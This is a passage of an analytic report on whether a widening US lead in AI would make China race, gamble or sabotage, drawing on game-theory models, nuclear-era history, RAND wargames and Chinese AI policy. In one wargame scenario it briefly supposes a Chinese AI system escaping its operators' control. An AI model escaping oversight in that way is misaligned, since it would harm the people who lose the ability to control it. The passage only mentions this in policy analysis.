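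*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Their knowledge grows partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy either a safer or a more powerful version of the technology. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

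Whether a wider lead calms the race depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, a gap is less risky than a level race. If hostility is high and the laggard still has a reasonable chance, it cuts corners, and the risk would fall if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level may not risk being caught cheating, and one who is far behind gives up. A runner who is slightly behind can win only by cheating, and the leader may take more risks in response.

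This supports the hope that a wide lead would calm China, but also suggests that the present gap is a bad one. China is several months behind, has capable laboratories and regards the United States as a serious rival, so it seems more like a competitor slightly behind than one that has given up. Widening the gap might eventually discourage China, but the gap would first pass through sizes at which gambling looks worthwhile. Because greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model, a policy that widened the gap while worsening relations could easily do more harm than good.

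The model also complicates the plan to use a lead for safety research. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state may be tempted to deploy it instead of waiting or choosing a weaker version. Further improvements reliably reduce the overall risk only once the technology is past a certain level of safety.

### Giving up or gambling

Stafford and colleagues cite economic research on patent races in which followers give up when the gap is large. But in much of that research, the harm from racing is money wasted on losing projects, not a disaster that everyone shares. A company that loses a patent race can also move on to another product, while a government that thinks its survival is at stake has no such alternative. The comparison is therefore weakest for governments that see the AI race this way, which is the case most relevant to this report.

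Falling behind can also make a bad bet attractive. Suppose a laboratory has one attempt left to overtake its rival on some test and must gain more than eight points to do so. A careful method will certainly gain four points. A reckless one has a one in five chance of gaining ten points and otherwise loses five, an average loss of two. Only the reckless method can win, so a laboratory that cares only about winning will choose it. If the same laboratory were eight points ahead, it would have no reason to gamble.

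A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

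Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. In one full version of the analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% if both players had just chosen safely. A second version, which left out the players' opening choices, gave a similar estimate that was not statistically significant. But among players who had just chosen unsafely themselves, being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. The opponent's last choice predicted risk-taking more reliably than the lead did, with players more likely to take risks after their opponent had.

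I would not put much weight on the effect of position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set out to test whether a higher maximum risk or a cautious temperament made people choose safety, and the data supported neither idea. They looked at position afterwards. Nobody in the experiment could leave the race, the gaps were small, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. The result is evidence that people who are slightly behind may gamble, but it doesn't show that a country far behind would.

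The effect of a lead also depends on what the competitors know about each other. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may concede. But better information can reveal that the race is close, which gives both sides reason to cut safety sharply. Beijing would not be discouraged by a wide gap if it underestimated that gap, and Washington would not become careful if it underestimated a narrow one.

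### When both sides would prefer to slow down

Abraham and colleagues, whose paper RAND published, start with two evenly matched countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates also imposes a cost c on both, representing the danger of an uncontrolled system, misuse or war. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

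(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the better chance of winning. For example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is greater than 10. The table gives one country's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| One country's choice | Other country keeps to baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 |
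| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

Each country gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating reduces a country's payoff by 20 instead of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets only 56, so neither has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back. Raising B, the value of second place, has the same effect. If B is 60 and accelerating still reduces the payoff by 10, a country that accelerates alone gains only 8 before that reduction, so it does better by holding back.

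Restraint is still fragile in those cases. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because the rival's choice already creates the danger and holding back would only lower the country's own chance of winning. This assumes that one reckless country creates as much risk as two. If a second reckless country added to the danger, the follower would have some reason to stay careful even if the leader did not.

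Time helps as well. In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. They earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint holds if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is each country's return per round when both hold back, and F is the return to one that accelerates alone. With the numbers in the table, the part in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 6. If the chance is 10%, a difference of 0.67 is enough. Countries that think AGI is distant can therefore afford restraint more easily, provided that careful development pays better in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues also show that the threat of permanent acceleration can keep patient countries in line, but only if each can tell when the other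 is cheating.

### When sabotage is a choice

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is less encouraging. It also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions in which the two might cooperate appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

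Both papers find that fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation possible. They differ on repetition, because in Abraham and colleagues' model a long future can help the countries restrain each other. Root's result is a reason not to assume that a country that stops racing will also leave its rival alone. But sabotage is an equilibrium in his model because of the payoffs he chose, so the result is not evidence of how likely Beijing is to see the payoffs that way.

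*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, raises a similar worry with a different argument. It argues that the beliefs that make a government want to win the race are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, each government will see the other's progress as a threat to its existence and may use force to stop it. Racing also leaves less time for safety, so the winner may lose control of the superintelligence it has built.

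Aschenbrenner accepts both assumptions, so this is a serious problem for him. He can answer that a wide lead would give the United States time to keep control of its systems. But the danger of attack remains, because Chinese leaders who shared his beliefs would have reason to prevent a lead large enough to make Americans feel safe. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can avoid this problem, but has much less reason to want the lead.

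### What makes a wide gap calming or dangerous

The RAND model does not include a lead, but a small change can add one. A country deciding whether to accelerate alone compares the cost c with the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by A − B. Accelerating might raise that chance from 50% to 70% in a close race, as in the earlier example, but only from 5% to 10% for a country far behind. The next table keeps A at 100 and the cost at 10, and assumes that the leader holds back.

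| Follower's position | Value of second place (B) | Expected gain from accelerating | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 20 | 16 | Accelerates |
| Close behind | 60 | 8 | Holds back |
| Far behind | 20 | 4 | Holds back |
| Far behind | −200 | 15 | Accelerates |

When second place is worth 20, widening the gap calms the follower. When second place means something like the loss of the regime, represented here by −200, even a small chance of winning is worth the danger. The same 5% to 10% improvement is therefore worth pursuing in the fourth row, though it was not in the third. Beijing's view of life under American dominance can matter more than the size of the gap.

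A good agreement could make second place more tolerable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses one in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Aschenbrenner would make the offer only after the United States was certain to win, when the gap may already be too large. The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposal were hostile. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

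A follower that has given up racing may still want to delay the leader. Suppose a covert operation would raise its chance of being first from 5% to 10%, just as acceleration would, but at an expected cost of 3 instead of 10. In the third row of the table, the operation would be worth 4, so the follower would sabotage the leader even though it would not race. Better security at American laboratories could change this by making the operation less likely to succeed. A larger lead would change it only if it put the follower so far back that delaying the leader no longer helped.

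Export controls and measures against distillation may therefore have mixed effects. They make it harder for China to catch up, which could discourage it from racing. But they may also convince Chinese leaders that a dominant United States would treat them badly. They also leave Chinese laboratories with less to learn from new American models, and so with less reason to want those models released on time.

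## What states and players have done when a rival pulled ahead

The formal models do not settle whether a frightened follower gives up, takes bigger risks or attacks the leader. Governments have faced similar choices before, most often over nuclear weapons.

| Years | State ahead | Who considered attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | United States | Japan | Japan attacked |
| 1945–49 | United States | Some Americans | No attack on the Soviet Union |
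| 1963–64 | United States | United States | No attack on China |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Threats against China, but no strike on its nuclear sites |
| 1981 | Israel | Israel | Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor |

In four of these five cases, the idea of a preventive strike came from the stronger side. That is not surprising, because a stronger state can usually reach the target and expects to survive any retaliation. Covert attacks fit the same pattern. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

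The claim about China concerns how the weaker side would behave, so most of this history is better evidence about how Washington might treat a China that was catching up. The American analyst Jacob Stokes, for example, has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres.

### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

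The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Stalin responded by building his own bomb and spying on the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two.

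Stalin would have gained very little by attacking the United States. His air force could not have mounted a serious campaign against American laboratories, and a war would have exposed Soviet cities to atomic bombs. He could also deter an American attack without atomic bombs of his own, because his army could threaten Western Europe and the Americans had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Some American officers and commentators wanted a war before the American atomic monopoly ended, but Truman rejected the idea.

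Stalin took a risk before he had the bomb by blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, but he did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city. He made his most dangerous decision, to approve North Korea's invasion of the South, in 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test. The Communist victory in China probably influenced him too, so the bomb may not have been the main reason. Still, the order of events fits poorly with the view that a follower is most dangerous when it is furthest behind.

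This case supports the view that a state able to copy the leader will prefer copying to fighting. Historians know of no attempt by Stalin's agents at Los Alamos to sabotage the work they were stealing. But Stalin's restraint is weaker evidence about China than it looks, because he had no way to damage the American project from a distance. A Chinese intelligence service, by contrast, could try to corrupt an AI model over a computer network.

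### The strike on China that Washington decided against

In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead of China but worried that it would soon have the bomb. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams against them, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. American officials also discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), the fullest account, describes a huge American intelligence effort to follow the Chinese programme.

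Kennedy's own intentions are less clear. In January 1963 his national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues most on the president's mind. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would join in action against China. Some historians think he had a military strike in mind, while others think he had no definite plan.

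A State Department study that helped settle the matter concluded that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Washington would still face low-level border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries, and it could rely on nuclear deterrence. The study recommended no change in policy, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received it favourably.

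By September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advisers preferred letting China test a nuclear weapon to attacking without provocation. A strike would have risked a wider war in Asia and probably only delayed the Chinese bomb. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

American officials held back largely because they decided that a Chinese bomb would not overturn the balance of power. Chinese officials would have the same reason for restraint if they reached a similar conclusion about American AGI. The parallel is imperfect, because it is easier for the stronger side to be relaxed. Beijing would be worried about whether China could still protect itself, while the State Department was asking whether the United States would remain dominant.

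In the same years, China was behind the United States, which had at least ten times China's income per head and could have destroyed its cities. *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (Nautilus Institute, 2012) reports that China's leaders decided in May 1958 to build nuclear weapons to provide for their own security. They also asked Moscow for scientific and technical help. Another State Department study, from October 1963, said the bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, the National Security Archive reports.

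In August 1958, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, and it faced an American nuclear threat during the crisis. But the dispute was about Taiwan, and China made no known attempt to stop the United States from building better weapons. It responded to a very large gap in nuclear technology by building nuclear weapons of its own.

### A border war that nearly grew

In 1969 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had a few. On 2 March that year, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed about 30 of them. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Beijing meant the ambush to deter further Soviet pressure along the border. Moscow saw it as aggression. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked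 China's nuclear sites.

Moscow had good reasons not to attack. It could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon, a ground war against so large a country might have lasted years, and Washington made its disapproval known. The threat alone got China to agree to talks that autumn, but Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack enough to leave Beijing in October.

The Soviet Union in this crisis is another example of a stronger state considering preventive action, but China's side is more relevant to the present question. In 1969 a much weaker China used limited force as a warning, apparently confident that it could control the consequences, and within months it faced a possible nuclear attack. Some strategists expect minor sabotage of AI projects to signal where a rival's limits lie, but the Soviet Union misread China's signal.

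The ambush is evidence against the idea that a weak China would be too cautious to use force. But China's grievance was over a border, so the ambush does not show that falling behind in AI would make Beijing do so.

### What Israel gained by striking first

Israel had nuclear weapons by 1981, though it has never acknowledged them, and Iraq had none. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun operating, and all of them returned. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. These consequences were minor compared with any of the wars that other governments had contemplated.

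The raid destroyed its target completely, but in the long term it may have increased the danger it was supposed to remove. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to show that the attack prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

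A Chinese attack on an American data centre could backfire in the same way. American laboratories now compete with one another under limited government direction, and an attack might lead Washington to give them money, protection and an urgent national purpose. Beijing would accept that risk only if it expected the attack to delay American progress long enough to be very useful. An American strike on a Chinese project could spur China's government to do the same for its own laboratories.

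### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 is the main case in which the weaker side struck first. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's, and the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. According to Fearon's theory, a declining state should worry about a large, rapid and foreseeable shift in power like this one.

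Yet the immediate trigger for Japan's attack was the loss of American oil, not the start of the shipbuilding programme. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and by August Japan could no longer buy American oil, which had supplied about four-fifths of its needs. The navy had enough in storage for perhaps two years. In exchange for renewed trade, Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, which Japan's leaders regarded as surrender.

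Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war and hoped the Americans would settle early. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that they made a reasoned choice between a very risky war and a slow decline that they thought certain. The war ended in 1945 with the destruction of the Japanese empire.

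Japan's case suggests that denying China a vital resource may provoke it more than a widening gap would. Japan faced both at once, and it is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough to provoke it. Its leaders could see from the shrinking fleet ratio that waiting would make things worse, and the embargo forced them to decide by a certain date.

A country can cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips, as it can with oil, but chips already in use keep working for years after supplies stop. China also makes its own chips, though they are worse. A chip embargo therefore leaves Beijing more time to find an alternative than the oil embargo left Japan. Japan could also capture working oilfields, whereas an invasion of Taiwan would cut off the foreign machines and supplies its chip factories need. War over Taiwan could deny chips to the United States, but it would be a poor way for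 China to get them.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A strike on the American AI industry would damage things that China uses or hopes to copy, because AI is already in use in offices, factories and hospitals, including many outside the country that developed it. Israel had no such stake in Iraq's Osirak reactor, since a bomb does nothing for its owner's economy and rivals lose nothing commercially if someone destroys the programme that makes it.

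Nuclear programmes are also easier to see than AI programmes. A test produces an unmistakable explosion, and reactors are large buildings in known places. Governments still misjudged them badly. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, although the United States was ahead. The United States responded by building more missiles rather than attacking, which is mildly encouraging. But American spy satellites eventually disproved the missile gap by photographing Soviet launch sites, and no photograph could show what an unreleased AI model can do.

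Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that most of the danger comes from a long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate. She concludes that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable. She is probably right that ambiguity is dangerous, but faster development would shorten the ambiguous period only if AGI arrived in a form that everyone recognised. Frelinger says in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast with Mueller, that countries may frighten themselves and behave unpredictably because the competition is about expectations of the future.

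The other large difference is ownership. Israel had a single reactor to destroy, built by a government. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً*, an Arabic summary of an analysis in The National Interest, reports that private companies produced more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025. This leaves an attacker with no single place to hit. According to the analysis, it also makes national capability hard to measure, especially as no single test covers everything the models do.

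Of these differences, commercial use and scattered ownership make a decisive strike less attractive than it was in 1981, but poor visibility makes a mistaken strike more likely. Cyberattacks also let a weaker state do harm that Stalin could not have done, so followers may have shown restraint in the past partly because they lacked opportunities that exist now.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A weaker state has therefore already attacked an American company's computing infrastructure, though it did so during a war and outside the United States. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow AI development.

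### What players do when a rival nears AGI

No government has faced a rival on the edge of AGI, so researchers have asked people to imagine it. Girven, who works on RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players, including policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

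Predd and colleagues describe six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise, in which players act as advisers to an American president. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI first and asked the government for help.

The players disagreed about how much to risk, and their beliefs about AGI explain much of the disagreement. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

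They all had the same news about China, so the news alone did not determine how aggressive they were. If Chinese officials disagree about AGI to a similar extent, Beijing's reaction to a wider gap could depend heavily on which officials take part in the decision.

Another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, put its players closer to the position of a state that has fallen behind. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the president's top national security advisers. In the scenario, they learned that China had built LING MAO, an AI system that could find and repair software flaws. American spies were rapidly losing access to Chinese networks as the system fixed the flaws they had relied on.

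Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffered outages as a typhoon approached. The evidence suggested that Beijing was involved but did not prove it. China's AI might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might have been exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, LING MAO, or use their remaining access before they lost it. Others suggested stealing the model. Several called the choice "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought could justify risking retaliation. They favoured these options despite knowing little about what LING MAO could do, or even how good the comparable American systems were.

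This result, which involves Americans, is the best evidence from any of the exercises that falling behind can make officials aggressive. Their reasoning closely follows the commitment problem, since they thought their window to act was closing and feared permanent weakness. Chinese officials could reason the same way about their own access to American laboratories.

But players in Cyber Surprise were also under attack, and many might have recommended retaliating against a country that had switched off American banks even if its AI had been no better than theirs. The vanishing access is a third possible cause of their aggression, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of it came from the capability gap.

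### Intelligence Rising and the follower's use of force

Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, lets players take both sides. Teams play governments and AI companies as their technology improves. The designers have published lessons based on what facilitators remembered from 43 games over four years.

One of those lessons directly supports the claim that falling further behind could make China more aggressive. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). However, the facilitators did not count how often a follower attacked or compare small gaps with large ones. Cyber operations were much more common, and teams used them mainly for espionage. Like Stalin, the players favoured copying over sabotage.

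The facilitators also found that several teams often won together and that cooperation was hard to achieve. Companies in the game tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally, so some of the danger came from rivalry between firms and would have existed even without a gap between countries.

The results of such games can reflect the organisers' assumptions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. No Chinese player had decided to invade, so the link between the embargo and war shows what the people running the game found plausible. They may have been right, and Japan's history gives them some support.

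### Breakwater and the limits of role-play

Breakwater, a newer RAND game, is designed to explore almost the same question as this report. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published in April, examines when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The game gives equal weight to attacks by the leader and by the follower, since either could hope to improve its position.

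RAND rightly presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A game can reveal reasoning that analysts had overlooked, or show that experienced people find sabotage tempting. Analysts cannot use it to estimate the probability that China would attack, because the players are not a sample of Chinese leaders and a few dozen sessions are not independent trials.

Role-play probably makes players more aggressive than real officials. Nobody dies, no player loses a career, and a two-hour session rewards acting over waiting for better intelligence. Scenarios also tend to begin with a crisis. In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure, but the designers wrote those attacks into the story. The games were testing how American officials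 would respond, so they are not evidence of whether China would attack.

Other features of these games could make players too calm. Players don't spend years fearing for the survival of their regime, and they can be polite to colleagues on the opposing team. After an exercise in the style of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, one participant thought the Chinese side could have been bolder, though he wanted it to press harder for an early deal. A later version of the exercise gave China a competent leadership that found both American dominance and the risk of extinction unacceptable. Instructions like these strongly affect how China behaves in a game.

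RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on the larger series of 26 games, including Cyber Surprise, to identify the preparations and plans governments would need, rather than to test the claim about China. A better test would be to run one scenario many times with Chinese specialists, or ideally former Chinese officials, in the Chinese roles. The groups would vary in whether they were six months or two years behind and whether they expected the gap to grow, and nobody would suffer an attack or an embargo first. If the groups falling behind fastest still chose sabotage more often, the gap itself would be the most likely reason.

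## The claim that China is running a different race

Most of these games, like most theories of preventive action, assume that Chinese leaders want to reach AGI first or fear that the Americans will. Several China specialists doubt this. Their view, the different race thesis, is that China competes mainly on adoption, cost and industrial use of AI, so a wider gap at the frontier should worry Beijing less than Americans expect.

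### The case for the thesis

Kyle Chan set out this claim in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026). He accepts that Chinese companies are rushing to build first-class models, but finds that most of them talk much less than American companies about AGI as a turning point in history. They compete on efficiency, adoption and what he calls physical integration.

Efficiency means getting more out of few chips. Chinese laboratories build models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and store their parameters as less precise numbers, which can halve the memory a model needs. Chan concedes that distilling American models may explain some of the results. Adoption means giving models away so that developers everywhere build on them, then selling support and computing services. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, delivery drones, humanoid robots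 and phones that can order a meal by operating apps. China can make these devices cheaply and in large numbers.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April 2026, states that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries at once and are not aiming for AGI.

The *American Affairs* essay *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests that Beijing has sincerely, and perhaps correctly, judged where the benefits of AI will end up. It traces the most influential Chinese view to Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which compares AI to electricity. After a breakthrough, Lee argued, the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many ordinary engineers who find uses for it. He thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. The essay warns against assuming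 that the Chinese government shares his view of AGI.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, applies a parable from game theory to the race in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch hares alone. Graylin says America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares in factories, hospitals and developing countries. The parable assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the stag can be caught alone. American laboratories might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. Graylin separately argues that this wouldn't matter much, because rivals would soon copy whatever the leader built.

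The most recent statement of this claim is an autumn 2026 article in Foreign Policy, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval summarises in Russian. The article compares Washington's attention to model scores with the false missile gap of the 1950s. It argues that Americans may now be making a worse mistake by measuring the wrong thing, since Beijing judges success by how widely people use AI. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

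These figures show where China is strong, but not that it is winning the adoption race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week.

### What the AI Plus plan asks for

The best policy evidence for the thesis is AI Plus, a plan published in August 2025 by China's cabinet, the State Council. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. American Affairs notes that the plan doesn't mention competition or the United States. The US government's AI plan, published a month earlier, is titled "Winning the Race".

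AI Plus sets targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it isn't clear what the percentages measure. American Affairs describes them as targets for the "deep integration" of AI with the six fields, while the Foreign Policy article describes them as targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices, and adds that the meaning is uncertain. The difference matters because a country could reach 70% for smart devices largely by replacing old phones, while integrating AI into hospitals and steelworks would mean reorganising how people work.

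Reports of progress are just as hard to interpret. *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) reports that information released before a July conference put AI adoption in major Chinese industries above 80%. If that figure used the same measure as the plan's 2027 target, China had already passed the target. The consultancy IDC estimated that by mid-2025 nearly half of Chinese industrial companies were using specialised models or agents. Chinese local officials earn promotion through visible achievements in sectors that Beijing favours, so they have a strong incentive to count adoption generously.

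The targets are better evidence of what the government wants. In January 2026, ministries called for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration uses in manufacturing by 2027. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

Even so, China's policies aim to advance AI itself as well as its adoption. China's first national AI plan, in 2017, aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI development. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 mentions AI more than 50 times and calls for breakthroughs in its fundamental theories and core technologies, as well as for leadership in industrial applications. AI Plus begins with science and includes automated research and development, the use where having the best model matters most.

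The state also spends heavily on AI. A national AI investment fund began with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the Bank of China has announced plans for 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of finance. But when Chan wrote, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese figures cover several years and leave out private investment. Still, it fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke's observation, in a 2025 article for The Wire China, that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

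### Three reasons for not racing

The thesis describes what China is doing, but its supporters give different reasons for it and often combine them:

1. Beijing prefers adoption. It thinks that using AI throughout the economy will make China richer and stronger than reaching AGI first would. American Affairs leans towards this explanation.
2. Beijing lacks the chips. It would compete at the frontier if it could, and has made the best of what it has. Chan considers this part of the explanation, along with policy.
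3. Beijing doubts the method. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there.

The three explanations imply different Chinese reactions to a wider gap. The predictions below are inferences from those explanations, and the thesis's supporters don't set them out.

| Why China is not racing | Likely reaction to a wider gap | Evidence that would support this explanation |
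|---|---|---|
| It prefers adoption | Little reaction | Extra chips go to factories and services |
| It lacks chips | Pressure for chips, and more copying | Extra chips go to training frontier models |
| It doubts present methods | Calm, then a sudden reversal | A crash programme follows a striking American advance |

A government that cared more about adopting AI than about having the most capable models might copy useful ideas from American models as they improved, but losing the race to build the best ones wouldn't change its plans.

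A shortage of chips would be a much less reassuring explanation. It would mean that China is in the same race as the United States but at a disadvantage, and that smuggled chips, distilled models and stolen research would become more valuable to it as the gap widened. If copying could no longer keep the gap small, Beijing would have the motive for sabotage that MAIM's supporters describe.

If Chinese leaders thought language models were a dead end, they wouldn't fear an American lead in developing them. But one convincing demonstration could change their minds, and by then the lead might be large and growing quickly. They would have to decide how to respond within months, without the years of preparation they would have had if they had always taken AGI seriously. Their advisers might instead be persuaded one at a time as models improved, which would make the reversal slower and safer.

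The explanations can also merge over time. A government that can't get enough chips has good reason to decide it never needed them, and its officials may come to believe it. The best test of the government's motives is what it does when the shortage eases.

Something like that test has taken place. Washington relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best, and Beijing then restricted imports to protect China's own chip industry. By the spring of 2026, Graylin writes, the American commerce secretary's remarks suggested that Nvidia had sold none to China. A government desperate to close the gap quickly would have let its laboratories buy as many as possible. Beijing's choice makes sense if it thinks the decisive period is many years away, or if it fears dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time. The choice counts against the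 idea that a lack of chips fully explains China's approach, but it doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to the frontier. Chinese laboratories, which had to do without the chips, may also not have welcomed the restrictions.

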